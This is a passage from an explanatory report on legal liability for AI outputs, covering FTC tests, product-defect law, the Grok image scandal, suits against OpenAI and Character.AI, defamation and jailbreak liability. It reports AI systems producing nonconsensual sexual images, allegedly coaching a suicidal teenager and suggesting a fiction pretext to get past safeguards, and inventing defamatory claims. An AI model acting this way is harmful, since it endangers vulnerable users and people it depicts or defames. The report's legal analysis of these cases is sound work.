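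A provider could pass both tests with a model that refuses every sensitive question, so the standard includes a third test. It uses at least 500 further questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. The British and European laws set no comparable numerical limit on over-blocking, which means removing or refusing content whose value exceeds its expected harm. The Chinese limit covers only refusals, so a model can meet it by giving evasive or officially approved answers.

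The 90 per cent threshold allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, so a provider can pass with dozens of failures in its own test records. The questions deliberately concentrate on risky subjects, so this does not mean that one in ten everyday answers will be illegal. Providers must pass to enter the market, but the Measures do not exempt them from responsibility for what their models produce afterwards.

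## How an output is judged harmful when no rule names it

If an AI system tells a patient that a heart attack is indigestion and the patient is injured as a result, no criminal code lists that answer as an offence, so a regulator or a court must decide afterwards whether the firm broke a general duty. American law has four main tests for this. The first two are whether a practice is unfair and whether it is deceptive, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, can act on either. The other two apply in injury cases, where a court can find a product's design defective because the product was more dangerous than its users expected or because its risks outweighed its usefulness.

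### Unfairness and deception

Congress left the FTC's powers open on purpose. A 1914 congressional report explained that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", so if lawmakers defined and banned every known unfair practice, they would have to start again at once.

Congress defined unfairness in 1994, in terms close to those the FTC adopted in 1980. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Small losses can amount to substantial injury if enough people suffer them. Distress alone ordinarily does not count, which limits the test's use against chatbots that upset people without harming their finances or health. An injury is reasonably avoidable if people had reason to expect it and a means of preventing it.

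The test also covers tools that produce harmful things at a user's request. Neovi ran a website, Qchex, that let people create cheques drawn on a bank account but did little to verify that the account was theirs. Fraudsters used it heavily. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had done the harm, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2010 because the company had built a system that made the fraud easy. Account holders who had never heard of Qchex could not protect themselves in advance. People whose photographs a stranger feeds into an image generator have much the same difficulty protecting themselves.

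The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead or that anyone was harmed. A firm must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and lacking one is enough for a violation. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

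### Defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in most states the injured person must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. California's courts allow either test. Since 1978 they have also shifted the burden of proof under risk-utility, so once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the firm must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

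European law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A new EU directive expressly applies this test to software that firms put on the market after December 8, 2026. American courts are less settled on whether a chatbot is a product, and if it is not, neither design test applies.

The expectations test is awkward to apply to a new technology because ordinary users may not know how safe a chatbot could be, and a firm can lower their expectations by prominently warning them that the chatbot makes mistakes. California's courts therefore reserve the test for products that people understand from everyday experience.

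### One reply under all four tests

Suppose a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he has had a dull ache in his chest since lunch and feels slightly sick. The chatbot replies that this sounds like indigestion, suggests an antacid and adds that he should see a doctor if the pain gets worse. He is having a heart attack, and waiting six hours leaves him with permanent damage. The reply is a borderline case because it would have been right for most people who ask and it included a warning.

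Two firms could sell the same chatbot. One offers it for general use, with a clear notice that it makes medical mistakes. The other sells it as a health app whose answers are "checked by doctors", although no doctor checks them.

| Test | General chatbot with a notice | App "checked by doctors" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Uncertain: he could have called a doctor, but he had little reason to think the answer was wrong | Probably unfair: the claim gave him a reason not to seek a second opinion |
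| Deception | Probably not deceptive | Deceptive, even if every answer had been right |
| Consumer expectations | Probably not defective | Probably defective |
| Risk-utility | Defective if a better design was feasible | Defective if a better design was feasible |

The man received the same words and suffered the same injury in both cases. The cases have different results under the deception and consumer expectations standards because the firms said different things about their products, so an inspector who read only the transcript could not tell whether either firm had broken the law.

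Under the risk-utility test, whether a design is defective depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that 200,000 people a year ask a chatbot about mild chest pain, and 200 of them delay treatment for a heart attack because of its reply. If each delay does $200,000 of harm, the total is $40 million a year. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital, at $500 a visit, would cost $100 million, so the firm was right not to build it. But a chatbot that first asked about age, sweating and breathlessness might send only 20,000 people to hospital, including 160 of the 200. Those visits would cost $10 million and prevent $32 million of harm, which makes the existing design defective.

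The numbers in that calculation would most likely come from the firm's own records. If the firm has never measured how often its chatbot misses a heart attack, the injured man may be unable to prove his case in most states. In California, the lack of data may instead leave the firm unable to prove its case.

The FTC would make much the same calculation when weighing benefits under the unfairness test, but it would look at the firm's practice across all 200,000 conversations and could act before this man was hurt.

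### The Grok images

The most prominent case so far involves Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI (now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence) built into the social network X. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that in December 2025 all users received tools to generate and edit images. People soon found that Grok could edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes or change their pose.

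AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, 53 per cent contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these images showed people who appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that figure from a sample by counting sexualised images that appeared to show children, so some may fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, though even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a very serious failure.

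Virginia later alleged that most major developers had designed their products so that this could not happen. xAI's published instructions for Grok included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Vergnolle cites press reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025.

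X first restricted image generation to paying users, which in Virginia's words "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January, X told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account on X from creating intimate images of people. Virginia alleges that users could still make them through Grok's separate app and website.

British law already covered much of what happened. Ofcom explained in February that it was illegal to possess a sexual image of a child, whether or not a computer had made it, and to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. Parliament had passed an offence of creating such an image of an adult in 2025, but it took effect only on February 6, 2026, weeks after the images had spread. A gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots also limited Ofcom to investigating X itself.

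Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February it announced that researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, describes this as a behavioural audit. It meant Ofcom could gather its own evidence instead of relying on X's.

The results so far are modest. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that some pornography behind X's age checks had remained accessible to unverified accounts, a problem with no direct link to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and in October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children's access to harmful content, without making findings. The part about illegal content continues. As of October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision.

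The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read the three annual risk reports that X had published and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok either as part of X or as a "related system", though X might answer that Grok was a separate service. If Vergnolle is right, the Commission could find a breach without deciding whether any single image was illegal. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

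Since May 2025, US federal law has made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The law targeted users who posted the images, and the 48-hour takedown duty for platforms did not begin until May 2026. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, under general consumer protection statutes. Virginia claims the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and it seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation as well as the profits. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) similarly accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe.

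SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to make such images should be prosecuted. Neovi's similar argument about fraudsters failed. But the states may not need to settle who was responsible for each image, because they focus their cases on what the companies said.

### How the response hardened into a rule

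The EU's explicit ban on nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in pictures, took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system that makes lifelike pictures or recordings of a recognisable person's intimate parts, or of the person in a sexual act, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

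In January, a regulator who wanted to act had to ask whether X had managed a "systemic risk" well enough. From December, the question is whether a system makes a defined kind of image. Kaplow's account of rules and standards would predict this change, because the same facts had recurred many thousands of times.

The new rule still contains an open standard. Providers may not put a system on the market without "adequate technical safeguards", such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). An image generator that produces one illegal picture in a million attempts presumably has better safeguards than Grok had, but someone must still decide whether they are adequate. The wording may also leave out some of what people objected to in January, because an edited photograph of a colleague in a bikini does not obviously show intimate parts.

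A day after the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' apps but still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the finding supports Vergnolle's doubt about whether Europe needed another prohibition rather than more vigorous enforcement of existing laws.

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that governments moved quickly because the harm was already recognised and only the method of producing it was new. Regulators already accepted that consent matters for intimate images. The article predicts that regulators will turn next to models that write malicious software, impersonate particular people or give instructions for making dangerous substances, and also mentions targeted disinformation. The argument is more convincing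 for malicious software than for disinformation, because people disagree so much about which political claims are false and whether false ones do damage.

Regulators opened cases within weeks and X changed its product within days, but neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on X's conduct when the EU ban took effect. Lawmakers wrote the ban in response to a public scandal, without waiting for decisions to accumulate. British ministers brought the offence of creating intimate images into force while Ofcom was still gathering evidence, and in September Ofcom warned all platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. A case can therefore lead to a new rule long before it is decided, at least when almost everybody agrees about the harm.

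### The states against OpenAI

People agree less about how a chatbot should talk to an unhappy teenager. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight states filed separately in their own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints and finds that they share lawyers and much of their text. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits with the states' settlement with Meta two months earlier.

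The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT has encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions, given dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, and damaged critical thinking. They contrast these alleged harms with the company's assurances, which include an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app and a promise, allegedly broken, to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They cite whistleblowers' statements to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers.

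In a deception case, a court can compare what the company told the public with what its product did, and perhaps with what its staff knew, without settling hard questions such as what the best answer to a suicidal user would be. But general assurances of safety can be too vague to count as misleading in law, and "trustworthy and reliable", one of the descriptions the states challenge, is close to being too vague. A company that loses such a case could also comply by promising less, which would leave the chatbot as dangerous as before.

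Perhaps for this reason, the states want more than accurate advertising. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they are seeking penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates. Some of the demands would restrict work on self-improving AI models unless the company can demonstrate that the models share human values. Such orders would in effect be advance rules, although the statutes behind them do not mention AI. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, and that it will work with the states on industry-wide policies.

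Courts in nine states will now consider similar claims in parallel. They could easily disagree, and OpenAI would then have to follow the strictest ruling everywhere or run different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

The FTC is looking at related questions nationally. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in an investigation that began over the summer. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is relying on its ordinary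 power over unfair and deceptive practices. A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law, but Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### Fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC called Wyndham's poor security unfair. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never issued a rule about what security a hotel needed. It argued that a firm cannot obey a duty nobody has stated, and that the American constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid.

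A federal appeals court rejected the objection in 2015. The court held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, and that the statute required weighing costs and benefits, which any company could attempt for itself. After the second break-in, Wyndham had reason to expect that somebody might find its precautions inadequate. The FTC had also published complaints against other firms and a guide to data security.

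Three years later, however, a different appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court reasoned that the order did not specify what LabMD had to do, so a judge could not have enforced it. On this view, an open standard may be enough to establish that a firm did wrong, but the resulting order has to be specific. An order against an AI developer would need an instruction closer to "ask about age and breathlessness before calling chest pain indigestion" than to "give reasonable medical advice".

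The objection is also somewhat weaker because the FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order, which serves as a warning but may still be expensive for the firm, and heavy fines follow if the firm disobeys. State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately, but Virginia's $2,500 penalty applies only to wilful violations.

Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could turn a few words into a customer review with details the user had never supplied. In 2024 the FTC treated this as unfair and deceptive because the tool could fill the internet with fake reviews, and it barred the company from offering the service. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, after a change of government, the FTC cancelled the order. The tool's past outputs had not changed, so a lawyer advising a similar company in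 2024 could not have predicted the reversal from the statute alone.

Lack of notice seems to be a weak objection in the worst parts of the Grok case, since no developer needs a regulation to learn that sexual images of children are forbidden. The objection is much stronger for the reply about chest pain, where two careful doctors might disagree about what the chatbot should have said. Even there, a firm that has measured how often its chatbot misses heart attacks can better foresee the judgment than one that has not.

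### Free speech

A person could lawfully publish much of the text a chatbot produces. If the state fines a company because that text is harmful, critics may reasonably call the fine censorship, even when the statute is about products or consumers.

In *Regulating platform risk and design*, the Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller makes a version of this argument about online platforms. Keller thinks that words such as "design", "systems" and "risk mitigation" are often euphemisms for duties to suppress lawful speech. Keller asked ChatGPT what a platform would have to keep from children under the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before Congress. It listed nine categories, including violent content, although the Supreme Court has held that states may not generally ban such content for minors. On the Digital Services Act, ChatGPT advised platforms to act against "harmful content" as well as illegal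 content, although EU lawmakers had deliberately avoided requiring platforms to remove lawful material.

A chatbot's answers are poor evidence of what a law means, and Keller accepts that some may have been errors. But Keller is mainly concerned with how a hurried compliance officer might read the law, and the answers are better evidence of that. Courts have sometimes agreed, as in 2024, when a federal appeals court held that part of California's children's design code made companies act as censors for the state.

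Keller does not object to design duties such as rules on privacy, security and appeals against wrongful removal, which can change how a platform works without deciding what people may say. One way to apply this distinction to chatbots is to ask whether a firm could comply with a duty without changing the content of any lawful answer. A firm could add parental controls or keep better records without changing any answers, but OpenAI could not make ChatGPT less agreeable, as the states suing it want, without changing what ChatGPT tells people. The states call excessive agreeableness a design feature, and in an engineering sense it is one, but users experience it through the words in ChatGPT's answers.

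People disagree about whether a model's output counts as protected speech. Those who say it does argue that developers choose what their models will and won't say, much as an editor does, and that readers have a right to receive information whatever its source. Those who say it doesn't argue that no person decides to say any particular sentence, and that a developer often cannot predict it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, raised the readers' right in a case about a boy's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and allowed claims about the app's design to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

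Even if courts decide that AI output is speech, the law would not protect all of it. American law does not protect misleading advertising, so the deception claims against OpenAI and Musk's companies are safer than a claim that ChatGPT's opinions are harmful. But American law does protect some material that Britain bans. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children who did not exist. It did not extend that protection to altered photographs of real children, which people were making with Grok.

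The closest precedents for bad advice from a chatbot concern printed books and charts. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law, which did not cover the ideas in a book. The same court noted that judges had treated faulty aviation charts as defective products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. The man with chest pain also read text, but he relied on software to assess his own symptoms, which makes his chatbot more like the chart. An essay on the history of heart disease would be more like the encyclopedia, even if the same model wrote it.

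## Who pays: developer, deployer or user

If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can try to sue the person who wrote it. A chatbot composes its own answers, so if it produces the same accusation, there is no human author to sue. The victim could instead sue the developer, which trained the model, or the deployer, which offered it to the public in a product. In some cases the user who typed the request is also to blame. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

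### Section 230 when the system writes the text

Section 230, the American immunity for online services, covers only information that someone else provides. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that a chatbot's protection therefore depends on how its developer built it. A model that generates new sentences from patterns learned from internet text is unlikely to qualify. A system that can only quote existing web pages has a much better chance, because courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from web pages. Many chatbots fall in between, because they search the web, then paraphrase and combine what they find. A court would have to work out how much of the harmful passage came from a source and how much the system added.

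Even exact quotation can be risky. One system, asked what to do during a seizure, quoted the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system created the danger by leaving out the heading. Henderson and colleagues think a court might refuse immunity for that reason.

By this argument, the more a developer improves its model by training it on good answers it has paid people to write, the more it looks like a publisher writing for its own site, and the weaker its claim to immunity becomes. Feedback from ordinary users might not weaken the claim, but malicious users can manipulate that feedback. A company that cared mainly about immunity would therefore have a reason to choose user feedback, the less safe method. This is a prediction about incentives, and a developer that expects no immunity anyway has none to lose by training its model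 carefully.

A federal appeals court has since narrowed the immunity for recommended content. A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. A judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit in 2022 because of Section 230, but the appeals court revived it in 2024, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. If recommending other people's videos counts as a company's own speech, composing an answer presumably does too. However, other appeals courts have protected recommendations, and none of these cases involved a chatbot.

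The best-known early chatbot cases did little to settle whether Section 230 protects AI developers, because the companies relied on other defences. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, made a free speech argument when it first tried to have the Florida case over a boy's suicide dismissed. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 when a radio host sued it for defamation. Developers may be reluctant to argue that their models merely pass on other people's information, because in copyright cases they argue that their models create something new.

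### Suits over deaths

The boy in the Florida case, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died in February 2024, after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleged defective design, negligence, deceptive practices and wrongful death. In May 2025, the judge let the case continue, allowing design claims about the app's features, such as its lack of reliable age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

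The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the app and had known about its dangers, and the judge accepted that a supplier might be liable for its part in a defective product. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide how much of the blame, if any, belonged to Google.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's law on unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had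 broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards.

California's courts are handling suits of this kind against OpenAI together, as coordinated proceeding No. 5431. One judge can therefore decide questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family must still prove that the chatbot contributed to their loss. Henderson and colleagues expected this to be difficult. In earlier cases about speech and suicide, defendants could attribute the death to the victim's state of mind, and courts have usually required more than ordinary carelessness to hold anyone liable for words that led to a death. Design claims are partly a way to avoid that higher standard.

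### False statements about people

Defamation law normally requires proof of fault, which is awkward to apply when no person chose the words. A private individual must show that the defendant at least should have known the statement was false. A public figure must show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so courts must look at what the company knew.

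Henderson and colleagues distinguish between knowing that a chatbot sometimes invents things and knowing that it keeps making one particular false claim. Knowing about the particular claim is much more likely to make a company liable, especially to a public figure. Reporting a specific falsehood to the developer therefore strengthens any later lawsuit. But a developer that looks for such falsehoods to correct them also creates a record of what it knew, much as AOL would have done by screening its users' posts.

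What the user asked for also affects who is liable. If a user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed and the chatbot invents a robbery, the chatbot has made a false factual claim. But if the user asks for a story about a robber called Brian Lee and then passes the fiction off as news, the user, not the chatbot, defames him.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early test of developer liability. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the text as fact. The judge also found that Walters had failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any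 loss.

The ruling does not make warnings a general defence, because this journalist had good reasons to doubt the answer and did. Henderson and colleagues argue that a disclaimer should help only if it makes the user disbelieve the output. They mention lawyers who cited invented cases in court despite ChatGPT's warnings, and expect mistakes to surprise people more as the systems improve.

*Starbuck v. Google* is at an earlier stage than *Walters* was when OpenAI won. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24 Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the claims proceed. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel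 questions about AI for later.

Starbuck's unusual theory of fault is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, a claim based on the chatbot's own statements. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, Adams declined to rule out that the chatbot could review its own programming. This seems generous to Starbuck, since a chatbot that invents crimes can also invent an account of its training. At this stage, however, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling does not mean that Google defamed anyone. Starbuck can now ask for Google's internal records, which would be much better evidence than the chatbot's statements.

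In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a developer should pay for false information from its chatbot only if the developer was at fault. A man had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected his claim and held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise on its developer's behalf. It found that the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. It also found that the man had not shown that the mistake caused him any loss.

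### When a user defeats the safeguards

A user jailbreaks a model by wording a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. The user might claim to be writing a novel, or supply a long script for the model to continue. If the user then harms somebody with the result, a court has to decide whether the developer should pay for what the user did.

Henderson and colleagues imagine a person who jailbreaks a model and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. A court might treat that person as a superseding cause, a later wrongdoer whose act breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. This argument is stronger the more work the user put into changing the system. But the victim could reply that the developer should have taken reasonable precautions against such manipulation. Developers routinely try to jailbreak their own models before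 release, so they cannot easily claim that jailbreaks are unforeseeable.

The best argument for strict liability here is again that a court does not have to decide how much care the company should have taken. A judge would struggle to say whether it should have trained the model on another 10,000 attacks, added a second filter or delayed the release. The jailbreaker is also often anonymous or poor, so a victim who can sue only the jailbreaker may get nothing. In September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

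The argument for negligence begins with the fact that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. Strict liability would make the developer an insurer against its customers' crimes, even when it had done everything a sensible company would do. The burden would be heaviest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot repair a copy after somebody has removed its safeguards. Such a developer might stop releasing models that do more good than harm. (Of course, a supporter of strict liability could answer that an inability to recall a dangerous product is a reason to be more careful before releasing it.)

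American courts can find a company negligent even if it was as careful as its competitors. Negligence would otherwise be a weak rule, since companies could escape it by copying each other. In a famous 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable after they lost the coal barges they were towing in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. Neither the *T.J. Hooper* nor the other tug had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings, but most tugs at the time did not carry one. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

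An AI developer therefore cannot defend weak safeguards merely by showing that its rivals' are equally weak. But industry practice is still useful evidence, and a court without technical expertise may rely on it heavily. The radio was also a simple case because it was cheap, reliable and already on sale. A victim of a jailbroken model would have to identify a comparable safeguard and show that it would have stopped the attack.

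Strict liability seems better than negligence for rare and severe physical harm, where the user can't pay for the damage and outsiders can't easily see the most valuable precautions. Negligence is easier to justify when a model writes an insulting message that the user could have written without help. The developer might win that case under either rule, since the model made little difference.

*Raine* shows that jailbreaks can be simple. OpenAI says the boy bypassed its safeguards, while his parents say the chatbot itself told him he could get information by saying it was for a story. If a distressed teenager can defeat a safeguard with a single sentence, it is hard to hold the teenager mainly responsible for the harm.

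Courts can also divide the blame, but how much the victim recovers then depends on who has money. Suppose a penniless jailbreaker causes a $1 million loss, and a jury assigns 90 per cent of the fault to the jailbreaker and 10 per cent to the developer. Some American states would make the developer pay only its own $100,000. Others would let the victim collect the full $1 million from the developer and leave the developer to pursue the jailbreaker for the other $900,000.

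### Developers, deployers and hosts

A deployer usually cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation, so he did not have to find out which company had trained the model.

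In harder cases, responsibility depends on which firm's decision led to the harm. Suppose a health app runs on another company's general-purpose model and tells a man having a heart attack that he has indigestion. If the model gives bad medical answers wherever it is used, the developer may be liable. If the model would normally have asked about breathlessness but didn't because the app company had told it to keep replies short, the app company, as deployer, is more clearly at fault. Both may be liable if the developer knew that health apps were using the model and failed to warn the companies behind them about its errors.

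Henderson and colleagues think that a website that only hosts other people's models probably has Section 230 immunity because someone else supplied the models, even if the models' creators are not immune. A person who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home may therefore be the only realistic defendant.

Developers and deployers can also shift costs to each other by contract. A deployer might promise to reimburse the developer for damages, or the developer might offer deployers the same protection to attract customers. These agreements do not normally bind an injured third party, but they affect which firm gains from making the product safer. Two recent economic models cover this effect.

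### Can rules for deployers make AI less safe?

It may seem sensible to regulate the medical app and leave the general-purpose model alone, since the danger depends on how people use it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could backfire. In their model, a developer first brings its technology to safety level *s₀*. A specialist firm then adapts it for one use and raises safety to *s₁*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue in the simplest version equals *s₁*. The developer receives a share *δ* of this revenue, which the firms agree before either invests. The cost of safety rises with the square of what each firm contributes:

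*Developer's profit = δs₁ − s₀²*

*Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²*

Suppose the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now stop investing, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

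The last row of the table adds liability after the event, which Laufer and colleagues do not model. The specialist pays 0.2 for every unit by which safety falls short of 1.

| Regime, with revenue split equally | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
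| Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Charge on the specialist for missing safety | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.238 | 0.098 |

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. If the firms split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety however the firms divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. The range of harmful minimums widens as the developer's share grows. When the firms in the paper's example choose the split that maximises their joint profit under the rule, the developer takes 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

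A regulator would be unlikely to set such a minimum on purpose, but could do so by accident by applying a single standard to many different uses. In a simulation with three specialists, a minimum that applied only to the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

Strict minimums for both firms have the opposite effect and make both of them richer. Each would gain if both invested more, but once the revenue split is fixed, neither can trust the other to do so unless the law requires it. The charge in the last row also raises safety. It rewards the specialist for every improvement but doesn't guarantee that the specialist will make up for the developer's omissions, so the developer has no reason to cut back. In this model, the danger comes from a weak advance rule for deployers, not from making them pay for harm.

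*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds that a minimum safety standard for downstream firms does not backfire. One developer sells access to several competing firms, which are fined or lose reputation when accidents happen. The developer invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms decide how much further safety training to pay for. The standard raises safety if it is above the level the firms would choose anyway, and otherwise has no effect.

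Two assumptions explain most of the difference. In Laufer's model, the revenue split is fixed before the developer invests, so a developer that invests little keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after seeing the product and will pay less for a model that needs a lot of extra work. The models also differ in how the downstream firm responds to a poor product. Laufer's specialist, if no rule binds it, adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe by the same amount. Tsoy's firms have a target for total safety and fill any gap themselves. Tsoy attributes the different result to the simplified costs in Laufer's model and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

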